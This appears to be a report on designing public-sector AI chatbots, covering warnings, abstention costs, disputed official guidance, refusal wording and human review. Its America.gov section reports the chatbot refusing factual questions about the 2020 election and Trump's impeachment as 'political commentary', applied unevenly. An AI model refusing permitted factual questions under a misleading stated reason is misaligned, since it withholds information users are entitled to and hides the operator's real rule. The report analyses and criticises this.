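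In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should also be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. A business that runs a chatbot on Claude can narrow what Claude does but can't remove this requirement. GOV.UK Chat runs on Claude, so the requirement applies to how it should word a policy refusal.

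These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models fall short. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against such rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84 per cent on Anthropic's, and GPT-4.1 scored 79 per cent on OpenAI's, with lower marks on some important rules, including the one on regulated advice. Both models are now old, and each was judged by a model from its own company, which may have been lenient.

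OpenAI's notes on a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant list fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends as an improvement. That is probably right for casual conversation, but such a change could also remove a warning that a public service relied on. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, also from OpenAI, stresses good judgement in situations that a model's instructions don't address. A builder who wants the same wording every time should put it in the instructions or have ordinary software insert it.

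### Whether users notice caveats

Before people ask their first question, three screens in the GOV.UK app explain what GOV.UK Chat is for, that AI can make mistakes and how the service uses conversations, according to the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). The web version had three introductory messages about the technology and its possible errors, which the designers condensed into one for small screens. The public help page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), has a section headed "Double-check your answers", which says the links under each answer make this simple.

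The evidence for such warnings is weak. Blanchard (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies relevant to chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients and citizens. General warnings about false answers are among the easiest measures to introduce, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on an answer, and few directly measured whether people doubted or checked it, so they don't show whether users miss a caveat or notice it and carry on.

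TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) explains that the review separates doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and changing what one does. A warning acts mainly on doubt, and each later step loses people. Suppose 60 per cent of users doubt a wrong answer, 40 per cent of those check it, 70 per cent of the checks find the error, and 90 per cent of those users act on what they found. Then

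0.60 × 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 0.15

so about 15 per cent of users avoid the mistake. A warning that raised doubt from 60 to 80 per cent, which would be a striking success, would bring the total to only 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a builder should not reduce the estimated harm of a wrong answer by much because the screen carries a warning.

Links to sources might help with the second and third steps, though few studies have tested this. A public body's chatbot is also at a disadvantage because users may treat its answers as more authoritative than a general chatbot's. Users told GDS's designers that Chat felt more capable than they had expected of a government chatbot, and the designers tried not to overstate what it can do.

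Blanchard's finding about general warnings may not apply to specific ones. "AI can make mistakes" is equally true of every reply, so it gives the user no reason to check this one. A specific warning such as "The government has not yet set this rate" identifies the doubtful point, so the user knows what to look for. It seems likely to work better, but a builder should test it on real users before relying on it.

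### When abstaining costs too much

Giving no answer is a sound alternative to giving a misleading one if the user can get help elsewhere. An employer with an accountant loses a few minutes when a chatbot abstains, but a family carer with a benefits question at midnight may have nobody to ask, and may turn to a general chatbot that answers almost everything. DSIT lists round-the-clock help and fewer barriers to public services among the benefits of GOV.UK Chat, and people lose both if the chatbot abstains too readily.

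The cost rule can include this difference. Referring the employer cost £17 in the earlier example, which assumed a 0.15 chance that the user ends up with a wrong answer or gives up. For a carer without an adviser, that chance might be 0.50, which raises the cost to £52. If the system has a 0.70 chance of being right, answering costs £30, so if no staff are available, it should refer the employer but answer the carer. A cut-off based on the average user would withhold too many answers from the people who most depend on the service.

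Doubling the loss from a wrong answer, from £100 to £200, only moves the carer's cut-off from 0.48 to 0.49, because wrong information from elsewhere would also do twice the harm. So even if wrong answers harm people without advisers more, because they are less likely to spot a mistake, their cut-off barely changes. The calculation treats giving up as no better than a wrong answer, which sometimes understates the value of referral. Giving up does little harm when the question is about next year's wage, but a person who never claims a benefit may lose money every week.

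A cut-off of 0.48 would let the system give answers that are more likely wrong than right, which no public service should be comfortable with. The cut-off is this low mostly because a referral does so little for this user. If a good adviser were available at a total cost of £9, it would return to 0.91. Staff time is therefore worth most on topics where users have no one else to turn to, such as benefits.

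To decide how often an AI system should pass questions to a service's advisers, a builder needs the advisers' measured error rate on the questions the system receives. Public Sector Network reports that Ian Murray, then the UK minister for digital government, told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". If a system were much more accurate than the service's own advisers, it should send them very few questions, but Murray's remark is an official claim and can't replace that measurement.

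TechRepublic recommends narrowing a chatbot's scope, or pausing its expansion, if the organisation can't tell whether users check answers or whether serious questions reach a person. That is reasonable for questions where a mistake can't be undone, but applying it to every question would send many people to general chatbots that the public body doesn't control. A better policy is to leave out doubtful statements and still include something useful in the reply whenever possible. The carer who asks about a benefit at midnight may not get a decision, but the chatbot can still give the rules that are clear, say which fact is in doubt and explain how to ask a person in the morning.

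## When official guidance is incomplete, disputed or out of date

An answer can mislead even when its authority label is correct in every field. Guidance from the responsible body may leave out part of the law or not yet reflect a court ruling. The body may contradict medical experts or its own page from the year before. The government that runs a chatbot may also prefer that some questions go unanswered.

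### Guidance that leaves out part of the law

Agencies write guidance because few people can follow the law itself, and any simplification leaves something out. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) examines how this affects automated answers from the US government. Blank and Osofsky, both law professors, did the research for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to how other agencies work. They surveyed the automated guidance of every federal agency, checked two well-developed tools against the law, and interviewed officials responsible for such tools but not the people who use them.

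Emma, the virtual assistant of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), sorted typed questions into categories and showed the agency's information for that category. The Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) led users through fixed questions to an answer. The errors therefore came from the agencies' own simplifications, not from a language model generating false information.

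Blank and Osofsky imagined a permanent resident who wants to spend eight months abroad caring for a sick relative, and asked Emma whether permanent residents can leave the country for that long. Emma correctly replied that they are free to travel and that an absence of less than a year usually does not affect their status. But becoming a citizen generally requires five years of continuous residence, and an absence between six months and a year breaks it unless the applicant can show otherwise. The warning about this was on another USCIS page, which the user could reach only through a link about "physical presence".

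A checker that compared each of Emma's sentences with its source would approve them all, but a lawyer would probably have mentioned citizenship without being asked. A retrieval system can come closer to doing this than Emma could, because it can combine passages from several pages. The builder can program it to run a second search for consequences the user did not mention, such as "effects of a long absence from the United States", and give the model both sets of results.

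The tax tool made unsettled law look settled. In the researchers' example, a car salesman wants to deduct the cost of a business degree. He answers some yes-or-no questions and gets the answer that the cost is deductible. But the IRS has often challenged this deduction. Courts allowed it in cases from 1977 and 2005 and refused it in cases from 1983 and 1988. The tool's questions also don't cover his reasons for taking the degree, which could matter.

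Guidance can also be stricter than practice. During the pandemic, many permanent residents spent more than a year outside the United States. Emma's reply implied that their status was at risk, and the page it opened had advice to apply for a re-entry permit before leaving, which was no use to someone already abroad. But a border agency spokesman told a reporter that officers were deciding case by case and considering the lack of flights. Someone who read only the guidance might not have tried to go home.

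Blank and Osofsky picked these examples by hand, so they show how guidance can mislead but not how often it does. The tax tool did well on simple matters and gave the correct extended filing deadline for 2020. An agency may not notice bad answers. The answer about eight months abroad would presumably count as a success in USCIS's figures for Emma. USCIS reported in 2020 that Emma had responded to more than 35 million questions and had a "success rate" of 93 per cent in English, after a large fall in "I don't know" replies.

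For heavily used pages, staff can add two notes to the authority label: which law the page summarises, and which important exception or dispute it omits. With such a note, a chatbot could tell the salesman:

> The IRS's online tool suggests you can deduct this cost, but the IRS has challenged similar claims, and courts have decided them both ways. It's best to speak to a tax adviser before you claim.

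The model should not write these notes unaided, because it may misread the law, but it can flag a suspected conflict for staff to check. Staff also have to update the label when a court ruling makes the guidance out of date. The ruling on misdated ballot envelopes in Pennsylvania could have had this effect.

### Whether users can rely on the answer

The car salesman has little protection if he follows the tool. Its statements do not bind the IRS, which can refuse the deduction in an audit. If the IRS also tries to penalise him for negligence, he can defend himself by showing a reasonable basis for his claim, but the tool is not on the list of sources he may cite. He could end up owing money after following the government's chatbot, even though Moffatt recovered money after relying on Air Canada's.

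The tools gave users few or no warnings that the answers had limited authority, and little indication of which laws the answers were based on. No agency published an archive of changes to its answers, so a user who followed an answer might later be unable to prove what it had been.

Most of the officials seemed untroubled. *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance*, a summary by the same two researchers in The Regulatory Review, reports that these officials thought the tools merely provided "information", and that the public was not relying on it or should not be. But many people have to rely on it because they cannot pay a lawyer to check what an agency tells them.

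Blank and Osofsky recommended that agencies:

- tell users when the law is unsettled or contradicts the tool
- put effective dates on answers and keep a public archive of changes
- let users download a record of the conversation
- accept reasonable reliance on an answer as a defence against penalties
- honour the answer itself when it does not depend on details the user entered.

ACUS adopted 20 recommendations in June 2022 but was more cautious about penalties, asking agencies to consider whether and when good-faith reliance should be a defence.

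Dates, records and archives would cost little for a service that already stores labels and passages. Honouring wrong answers could be expensive, which is probably why agencies resist it. Having to honour them would also give agencies a financial reason to set a stricter cut-off.

### A dispute about vaccines and autism

A fuller label cannot help when the responsible body contradicts almost every other expert. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main public health agency in the United States, had long told the public that there was no link between vaccines and autism, but it changed its web page on the subject on 19 November 2025. According to Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025), a large body of good research has found no link, but the CDC now states on the page that one cannot be ruled out.

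The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who oversees the CDC and has long promoted the idea of a link between vaccines and autism, said he had personally ordered the change (Fortune, 2025). One heading on the page still read "Vaccines do not cause autism", now with an asterisk. CBS News reported that, according to a note at the bottom of the page, the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a senator and doctor who had backed Kennedy's appointment. The Hill (2025) reported the reactions of medical and public health associations, and Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link* described the government's plans for more research.

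| Body | Position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| CDC, before 19 November 2025 | There is no link | Michigan Public |
| CDC, new text | A link cannot be ruled out | Michigan Public |
| Department of Health and Human Services | It is assessing the causes of autism, including "potential causal links" | Bloomberg Law |
| American Medical Association | Decades of studies show no link | The Hill |
| Association of State and Territorial Health Officials | Researchers have tested vaccines rigorously for decades | The Hill |
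| Sean O'Leary, American Academy of Pediatrics | Vaccines do not cause autism | Fortune |

Later research has not supported the new text. In August 2026, Trump ordered changes to childhood vaccination and publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's own research had by then produced no evidence of a link.

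A parent learns almost nothing from the cautious-sounding claim that a link between vaccines and autism "cannot be ruled out." Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, pointed out that no study can show that one thing does not cause another. By that standard, nobody can rule out a link between vaccines and left-handedness. A chatbot that shortened the CDC's text to "vaccines may cause autism" would make it sound like a finding.

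This page would defeat several of the safeguards described so far. A splitter that cuts pages at their headings, as GOV.UK Chat's does, could attach the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" to a passage that disputes it and put the explanation of the heading's asterisk in another passage. The replacement field would mark the CDC's earlier text as out of date. If the software then deleted that text, the model could not detect that the agency had reversed itself.

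The system might not warn of conflicting sources either, because it compares only passages of the same kind and counts the American Medical Association's statement as commentary. For factual questions, the builder therefore needs a separate check that compares official text with the positions of recognised expert bodies.

The CDC's new text is arguably better labeled an "official claim" than official guidance or official analysis. It gives no instruction, so it is not guidance. Its subject resembles that of official analysis, but Kennedy, a politician, ordered the change, and nine months later his own research had not supported it. Under the "official claim" label, the model would attribute the statement to the CDC under Kennedy instead of presenting it as a scientific finding.

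### Following, reporting or declining

When a system detects a dispute like this, it can follow the responsible body, report each position by name, or decline to answer.

Following the responsible body works well when that body's decision settles the matter. An employer owes only the legal minimum wage, even if an economist thinks it is too low. Similarly, a parent who asks which vaccines the federal government recommends should get the government's current list, even if paediatricians object to it. Following the responsible body also gives every user the same answer and keeps the AI system's unelected builders from overruling public bodies.

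An agency's announcement cannot settle whether vaccines cause autism. A chatbot that followed the CDC would have told parents on 18 November 2025 that there was no link, and two days later that nobody could rule one out, although the evidence had not changed.

Reporting each position by name shows users that a dispute exists and who is on each side. It suits the salesman's question, because the courts themselves have disagreed. On vaccines, though, a bare list would be misleading. "The CDC says a link cannot be ruled out, but the American Medical Association disagrees" sounds like an even contest. The reply should start with the evidence:

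Studies over several decades have found no link between vaccines and autism. One study of 1.25 million children found no association between the measles vaccine and autism. The American Medical Association says the evidence shows no link. The CDC used to say the same, but in November 2025 it changed its page to say a link can't be ruled out. The health secretary's own research had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026.

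Under this policy, someone has to choose which bodies to name, and a biased choice would bias the answer. Builders can reduce that risk by working with specialists to agree on a list for each subject before a dispute arises, and by publishing it.

Declining to answer is easiest to defend when a mistake would be serious and the answer depends on a judgement about one person. Someone who has been abroad for 14 months and wants to know whether a border officer will let them back in needs an immigration lawyer. A list of official positions could give them false hope. Declining also suits questions of value, such as whether the minimum wage is high enough, although the chatbot can still give the rates.

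However, if a chatbot declined every disputed question, anyone able to start a dispute could stop it from answering. For example, a minister could stop it from reporting decades of research by changing a single web page.

The policy should therefore depend on what could settle the question.

| Question | What settles it | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| What is the minimum wage now? | The regulations in force | Follow the responsible body |
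| Which vaccines does the federal government recommend? | The government's decision | Follow the responsible body, and mention any serious medical objection |
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Scientific evidence | Give the evidence, then each position by name |
| Can I deduct the cost of my business degree? | The law as applied to the user's circumstances | Report the disagreement and refer the user to an adviser |
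| Will a border officer let me back in after 14 months away? | An officer's judgement | Decline to predict, and refer the user to a lawyer |

A builder will need to write test questions for such cases, because existing benchmarks may not include them. The ODI's benchmark, for instance, treats one GOV.UK page as the authority for each answer.

### America.gov and the 2020 election

The US government launched a chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it draws on more than 29,000 official sources and that until 2027 it will only provide information, after which users should be able to complete applications and renewals. It runs on Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company.

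America.gov promises answers "only from official government sources". Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, notes that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. When one of those agencies changes its position, a chatbot restricted to official sources may have no access to medical associations' objections.

On its first day, though, official sources led America.gov to contradict the president. Trump has repeatedly and falsely claimed that fraud cost him the 2020 election. When reporters asked about this, the chatbot replied that federal assessments had not found fraud large enough to change the outcome. This answer met the standards set out so far because it reported official findings and attributed them to the government.

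*Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot's answers started to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again about the election that day, the chatbot replied that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Congress had impeached Trump and whether a court had convicted him of felonies.

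On 30 September the chatbot gave users different answers about who had won the 2020 election. When Lotz, a reporter for Axios, asked at about 9.15 that morning, it declined to provide "political commentary, including election results". It told her colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. By the time her article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting factual answers again (Lotz, 2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*).

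When the news agency AFP repeated the question about fraud that day, the chatbot replied, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." But it still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, citing official price statistics. AFP reported in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the chatbot's settings.

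According to the headline on Weissert's article, the White House was to blame for the refusals, but the later reports by Lotz and AFP did not determine the cause. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. Axios asked the General Services Administration, a federal agency, about the chatbot's rules but received no immediate response.

Experts offered Lotz several explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested that the questions might be near the limit of what the model treats as too political, so chance decides each reply. Gemini and Grok might also handle them differently, and the site reuses some stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that chance could be the cause, but added that the rules might steer answers towards what the president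 or his party wants.

Chance could easily explain the mixed replies on 30 September. If the system classed the question as political half the time, six people asking separately would all be refused or all be answered only about 3 per cent of the time. Chance is a weaker explanation for the first day, when more than one newsroom got factual answers before the refusals began. *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026) describes the same sequence as Weissert. A change of instructions would explain that sequence better, but the sequence does not show who made such a change or why.

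### When a refusal calls a fact "analysis"

Whatever its cause, the refusal about fraud relies on an ambiguity in the word "analysis". A public service may reasonably forbid its chatbot to produce its own analysis of an election, such as an opinion on why a candidate lost. Reporting what federal assessments found is a different task, because that analysis already exists and the chatbot only has to find it and name the source. The chatbot shouldn't withhold official findings just because they are analysis.

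Saying who won the election requires no analysis, because the electoral votes are on the official record. Comparing inflation under Biden with earlier periods takes more interpretation, yet the chatbot did it. So if the chatbot had a rule against analysis, it applied the rule unevenly.

There is a respectable case for a narrow rule. America.gov exists to help people with benefits, forms and deadlines, and a government chatbot that discusses elections may look partisan whatever it answers. An operator could decide to exclude all political history for that reason. The refusal should then give the real reason and a referral:

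> This service covers federal benefits and services, so it doesn't answer questions about past elections. The National Archives publishes the official electoral vote counts.

An operator misuses a policy refusal when its stated reason hides a different one. Outsiders can look for this by changing only the politically sensitive part of a question. If a chatbot reports who won the 2012 election but calls the 2020 result political commentary, its rule isn't about elections in general. They need to ask each version perhaps 20 times, on different days and from different places, because individual replies vary as much as they did in the Axios newsroom.

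The operator can answer most of these suspicions by publishing each refusal rule, with the date it took effect and the office that approved it. Blank and Osofsky recommended a public archive of changes to the government's earlier tools. An archive that also covered refusal rules would have shown whether anyone changed America.gov's instructions on 29 September.

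## Passing the question to a person

Escalating a question helps the user only if it reaches someone competent and the user gets their answer in time. A promise of "human review" doesn't guarantee this, because organisations use the phrase for three different arrangements.

### Three things called human review

Caddy, an AI assistant for advisers at the British charity network Citizens Advice, has the strictest arrangement. When an adviser asks about a client's problem, Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance and drafts a reply. A supervisor then reviews, edits and approves the draft, according to Stanford Justice Innovation. If the supervisor rejects it, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to *Introducing Caddy*. A wrong draft can therefore do harm only if the supervisor misses the mistake.

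Staff can also check answers after users have read them. *AI Chatbot* (2026), the Department for Business and Trade's transparency record for a chatbot that advises companies, describes in its "Human review" entry how analysts reviewed a sample of the answers from a trial with about 5,000 users. Sampling can uncover a common mistake and protect later users, but it comes too late for anyone who has already acted on a wrong answer.

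DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat uses the same heading for users checking the links under each answer. That takes no staff time, but it leaves the checking to people who asked because they didn't know the answer. Anyone judging a service should therefore ask who reviews the answers, and whether they do so before or after the user reads them.

### What the reviewer receives

Most handovers start when the outside check blocks an answer and a mistake would be serious enough to justify the staff time. The system should also hand over the question, regardless of its confidence, when a user asks for a person or reports that an answer is wrong.

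The software should then put together a short case file, so that the reviewer doesn't have to read the whole conversation and repeat the search. For the employer whose apprentice finishes the first year of training in mid-April 2027, it might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question, as typed | "My apprentice is 20 and finishes the first year on 14 April. Which rate do I pay for April?" |
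| Facts established | Monthly pay; the apprenticeship continues after April |
| Passages found | The apprentice rate (£8.31) and the rate for ages 18 to 20 (£11.27) |
| Authority labels | Both official guidance, in force from 1 April 2027, for the whole UK |
| Reason for doubt | Neither passage covers a pay period in which the first year ends |
| Model's draft | "Pay £8.31 until 14 April and £11.27 after that" |
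| Needed by | 28 April, when the employer runs the payroll |
| Reply to | The employer's email address |

Telling the reviewer the reason for doubt probably saves the most time. Without it, the reviewer might confirm that both rates are correct, which nobody doubted, and overlook the gap between them. Including the draft is riskier, because it sounds plausible but no passage supports it.

A service that passes questions to a person needs to handle the user's reply address separately from the message. The Department for Business and Trade's chatbot removes email addresses and phone numbers from a message and processes the rest. The service could do the same and store the address where the reviewer can use it but the model never receives it.

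### Who decides, and how soon

The right reviewer depends on what the system cannot determine. An adviser who knows the subject can judge whether a passage supports a claim. If it is unclear whether a page is still current guidance, the question should go to the team that owns the page, because an adviser would also be guessing.

At an eye hospital in Bangalore, 318 patients and their carers sent 1,992 messages to a chatbot called CataractBot over 24 weeks (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, 2024). The chatbot sent medical questions to the patient's own surgeon and questions about appointments or insurance to a coordinator. Each message to the surgeon contained the question, the chatbot's answer and some details about the patient. The surgeon could mark the answer as accurate and complete, mark it as wrong and type a correction, or pass the question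 to a coordinator.

If the surgeon did not respond within three hours, the software also sent the question to a second doctor. After six hours it reminded both of them, and three times a day it sent them a list of everything overdue. More than half of the medical questions reached the second doctor. The average check took 160 minutes, but once an expert had marked an answer as wrong, the correction followed in under two minutes on average. Most of the delay therefore came before the expert's verdict, and much of it was probably spent waiting for an expert to look at the question.

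The experts left only 1 per cent of the medical questions unchecked, but 25 per cent of the logistical ones. Most of the unchecked questions arrived the day before surgery, when anxious families repeatedly asked about the schedule. Sachdeva and colleagues also blame a lack of incentive, since adding a general correction to the chatbot's sources could save work later, but an answer about one patient's appointment could not be reused this way. A public service should expect the same problem, because the questions a chatbot can't answer from published guidance are often about a user's own case.

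### A handover that mostly failed

*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar chatbot that performed much worse at handovers. The chatbot served 20 community health workers in Rajasthan and answered most of their questions from official handbooks. When it found no answer, it forwarded the question to a panel of 15 nurse-midwives, the workers' supervisors. At least three of them had to respond before it could produce an agreed answer.

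Over 107 days the chatbot forwarded 264 questions to midwives but got agreed answers to only 19. The midwives accepted 1,491 of its 6,915 requests for help, and each question received an average of 2.3 responses, usually too few for agreement. The 19 answers took an average of 59 hours to arrive. By then the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere, and they often overlooked the chatbot's reply.

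Ramjee and colleagues had good reason to ask for several opinions, since the midwives had only 18 months of training. But when 15 people receive a question, each can assume that someone else will answer it. The midwives also worried about extra work and being held accountable for their replies. CataractBot's surgeons knew which patients were theirs, and that may be why so few medical questions went unanswered. The two settings differ too much for us to be sure, but naming one responsible reviewer and one deputy is a sensible default.

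The transparency records for GOV.UK Chat and the Department for Business and Trade's chatbot don't describe handing questions to staff, so they contain no figures on waiting, abandonment or resolution. The nearest British evidence is a randomised trial of Caddy, reported in the case study *Caddy* by DSIT's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and the local Citizens Advice charity that helped to develop the tool. Supervisors passed on 80 per cent of Caddy's drafts without changes, and an approved reply took about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue and twice as likely to report confidence in their advice. UKAuthority's *iAI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* says the results cover more than 1,000 calls. The results come from Caddy's own developers, and a confident adviser can still be wrong, but they show that a person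 can check a reply while a client waits.

### Returning the answer and correcting the sources

The answer should return through the same conversation, with the name of the office that gave it. The user may also need to reply. Experts using CataractBot sometimes asked patients for their hospital number, but when a patient sent it, the chatbot replied "I don't know" because it could not follow a conversation over several turns.

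CataractBot used a language model to merge each doctor's correction with its original answer, and sent the result to the patient without showing it to the doctor again. The researchers checked 60 of these merged answers and found no mistakes, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. When an answer includes a deadline or an amount of money, the reviewer should approve the final wording.

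A correction can also improve later answers if it is added to the source collection, but adding it needs separate approval. At the hospital, a senior surgeon reviewed the corrected answers and accepted 71 per cent, about half of them with edits. Some edits removed dates and staff names that applied to only one patient. Experts marked 66 per cent of the chatbot's answers as accurate and complete in the first four weeks of the study, and 85 per cent in the last four. The growing collection is the most likely cause, although the study had no comparison group.

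Experts can also disagree. One doctor approved an answer that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another changed it to two weeks. The senior surgeon added the correction without removing the older advice, and the chatbot began answering "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10–14 days". Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate section of the collection, which makes sense for medical preferences. Separate sections would be wrong for a minimum wage, because an employer's obligation can't depend on which adviser answers the question. The body responsible for the rule has to settle the disagreement.

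An adviser's reply needs its own authority label. It does not become official guidance just because a member of staff wrote it, and a reply about one apprentice may not apply to another. If the responsible body adopts the reply as guidance, the label can show this. If the reviewer finds that the original passage had the wrong label, staff should correct the label and look for other answers that relied on the passage. People who recently received those answers may still have time to act on a correction.

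### How many staff it takes

Suppose a service receives 10,000 questions a day, escalates 8 per cent of them and needs six minutes for each. The work takes

10,000 × 0.08 × 6 = 4,800 minutes, or 80 staff hours a day

If each adviser can spend six hours of a shift on these questions, the service needs 14 advisers on duty, plus cover for holidays and illness. Checking a random sample of 100 other answers at the same speed would add ten hours of work.

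Six minutes is a reasonable guess for questions with a good draft. Besides Caddy's four minutes, the Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* provides some evidence. Advisers at a British debt charity tested AI drafts of more than 500 letters to clients. Over 45 per cent needed no changes, and another 47 per cent needed less than two or three minutes of editing. But escalated questions are the ones that were hardest for the system, so they may take longer. At 15 minutes each, the same 800 questions would take 200 hours and need 34 advisers.

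The share of questions escalated matters just as much. In the invented results used earlier to choose a cut-off, a threshold of 0.90 held back 30 per cent of the answers. Handling all of those would take 50 advisers a total of 300 hours a day. A service with 14 advisers would have to use attributed answers, partial answers and referrals for most of the doubtful questions, and escalate only those where a person can make a difference.

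### When no one is available

GOV.UK One Login, the British government's sign-in service, offers a digital assistant at all hours and live chat with staff from 8am to 8pm, Monday to Friday, according to *Contact GOV.UK One Login*. Staff are therefore available for 60 of the 168 hours in a week. If the service in the staffing example kept the same hours and its 800 daily escalations arrived evenly, about 2,000 questions, or 200 hours of work, would be waiting on Monday morning. Twelve advisers working without a break would not clear the backlog until Wednesday afternoon, because new questions would keep arriving. Users ask less at night, so the actual backlog would be smaller, but it still would not be visible in a single average waiting time.

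The system should sort the queue by deadline and tell users, before they choose to wait, when to expect a reply. If a voter has to fix a ballot signature by Sunday and the office reopens on Monday, an escalated question will be answered too late. The system should give whatever part of the answer it can support, refer the voter to the election office, and list the office's opening hours. If no office will open in time, the system should tell the voter, who may still be able to find help elsewhere.

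The system should not release a blocked draft just because nobody has reviewed it yet. CataractBot shows patients its answer at once, marked as unverified, and notifies them when a doctor has confirmed or rejected it. This is useful for answers the chatbot can support from its sources and spares patients a wait of nearly three hours. But if an outside check has blocked an answer, showing it with an "unverified" label would override the block, and the user might act on the answer before the correction arrived.

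### An experiment with caseworkers

The cost rule depends on how often the person who takes over is wrong, and that may depend on whether the person sees the model's draft. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested this with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits, including SNAP, the American programme that helps poor households buy food. They don't decide who qualifies, and few specialise in SNAP because they have to cover a dozen or more programmes.

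The researchers first built a set of 770 difficult multiple-choice questions, based on mistakes that government auditors had found in real SNAP cases. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and at least two auditors confirmed each answer. The experiment used 89 of these questions. Each caseworker answered 45 questions, each with four or five options, without looking anything up.

The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer without help and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. Instead of using a live chatbot, they chose the suggestions in advance, with a convincing right one for every question and a convincing wrong one for 35 of the questions. This let them set how often each caseworker's suggestions were right, at ten levels from 53 to 100 per cent.

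| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of their answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% right | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% right | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% right | 51 | 76% |

Even weak suggestions helped on average, but the gains levelled off as the suggestions became more accurate. Caseworkers who received suggestions that were nearly always right still got a quarter of the questions wrong, because they rejected many of the correct suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and suspect that a lack of trust causes it. If a service had a very accurate system and reviewers like these, sending every answer for review would make its answers worse.

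The effect of a single suggestion depended on whether it was right and how hard the question was. The next table covers the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. The researchers sorted these questions by how well the unaided group had done on them.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
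| Medium (11 questions) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20 questions) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |

Correct suggestions tripled caseworkers' accuracy on the hard questions, but incorrect ones lowered accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly on their own.

The caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04), and more experienced caseworkers did little better on the test than newer ones. They reported following about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in how much they agreed with good and bad chatbots. The suggestions did not save time, as a typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

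A real handover would differ in several ways. The caseworkers had no source passages and could not search for any, so they could check suggestions only against their own knowledge. The test used the most plausible wrong suggestions available and the most helpful right ones, which probably exaggerates both the harm and the benefit. About 37 per cent of the participants failed a demanding attention check, but the results were similar without them. The test also covered only one programme in one state, and the caseworkers said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work.

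### Whether reviewers should see the draft

The table makes it possible to estimate when a draft helps. Let a be the share of drafts that are right. Showing the draft raises the reviewer's accuracy if

a > loss from a wrong draft / (gain from a right draft + loss from a wrong draft)

On the easy questions, a right suggestion added about 10 percentage points and a wrong one took away about 45, so suggestions help on average only if the share that are right, a, is above 45/55, or roughly 0.8. The threshold is about 0.56 for medium questions and 0.17 for hard ones.

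Escalated drafts are worse than average because the system escalates drafts when its confidence is low. In the earlier invented results, 219 of the 300 answers held back were right (73 per cent). Showing these drafts would help reviewers on medium and hard questions but hurt them on easy ones. The exact threshold is unreliable because the estimate for easy questions comes from only four questions. The pattern still makes sense, because a draft offers little help to someone who knows the subject, and trusting it could do more harm than good.

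Many public bodies would send doubtful questions to specialists, who may find most of them fairly easy. In the safest design, the specialist sees the question, the passages and the reason for doubt, but sees the draft only after choosing an answer. The software can then highlight any difference between the two, which may catch a specialist's mistake. Reviewers who cover many subjects, like the caseworkers in Los Angeles, should probably see the draft from the start, with the exact words of the source beside it.

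Hiding the draft slows the specialist down, but the experiment could not measure this effect because its participants chose an option, which takes less time than writing a reply. Caddy's developers say its process is much faster than having a person research and type an answer. A compromise is to hide the draft only while the specialist decides on the substance, then let the model turn that decision into a full reply for approval.

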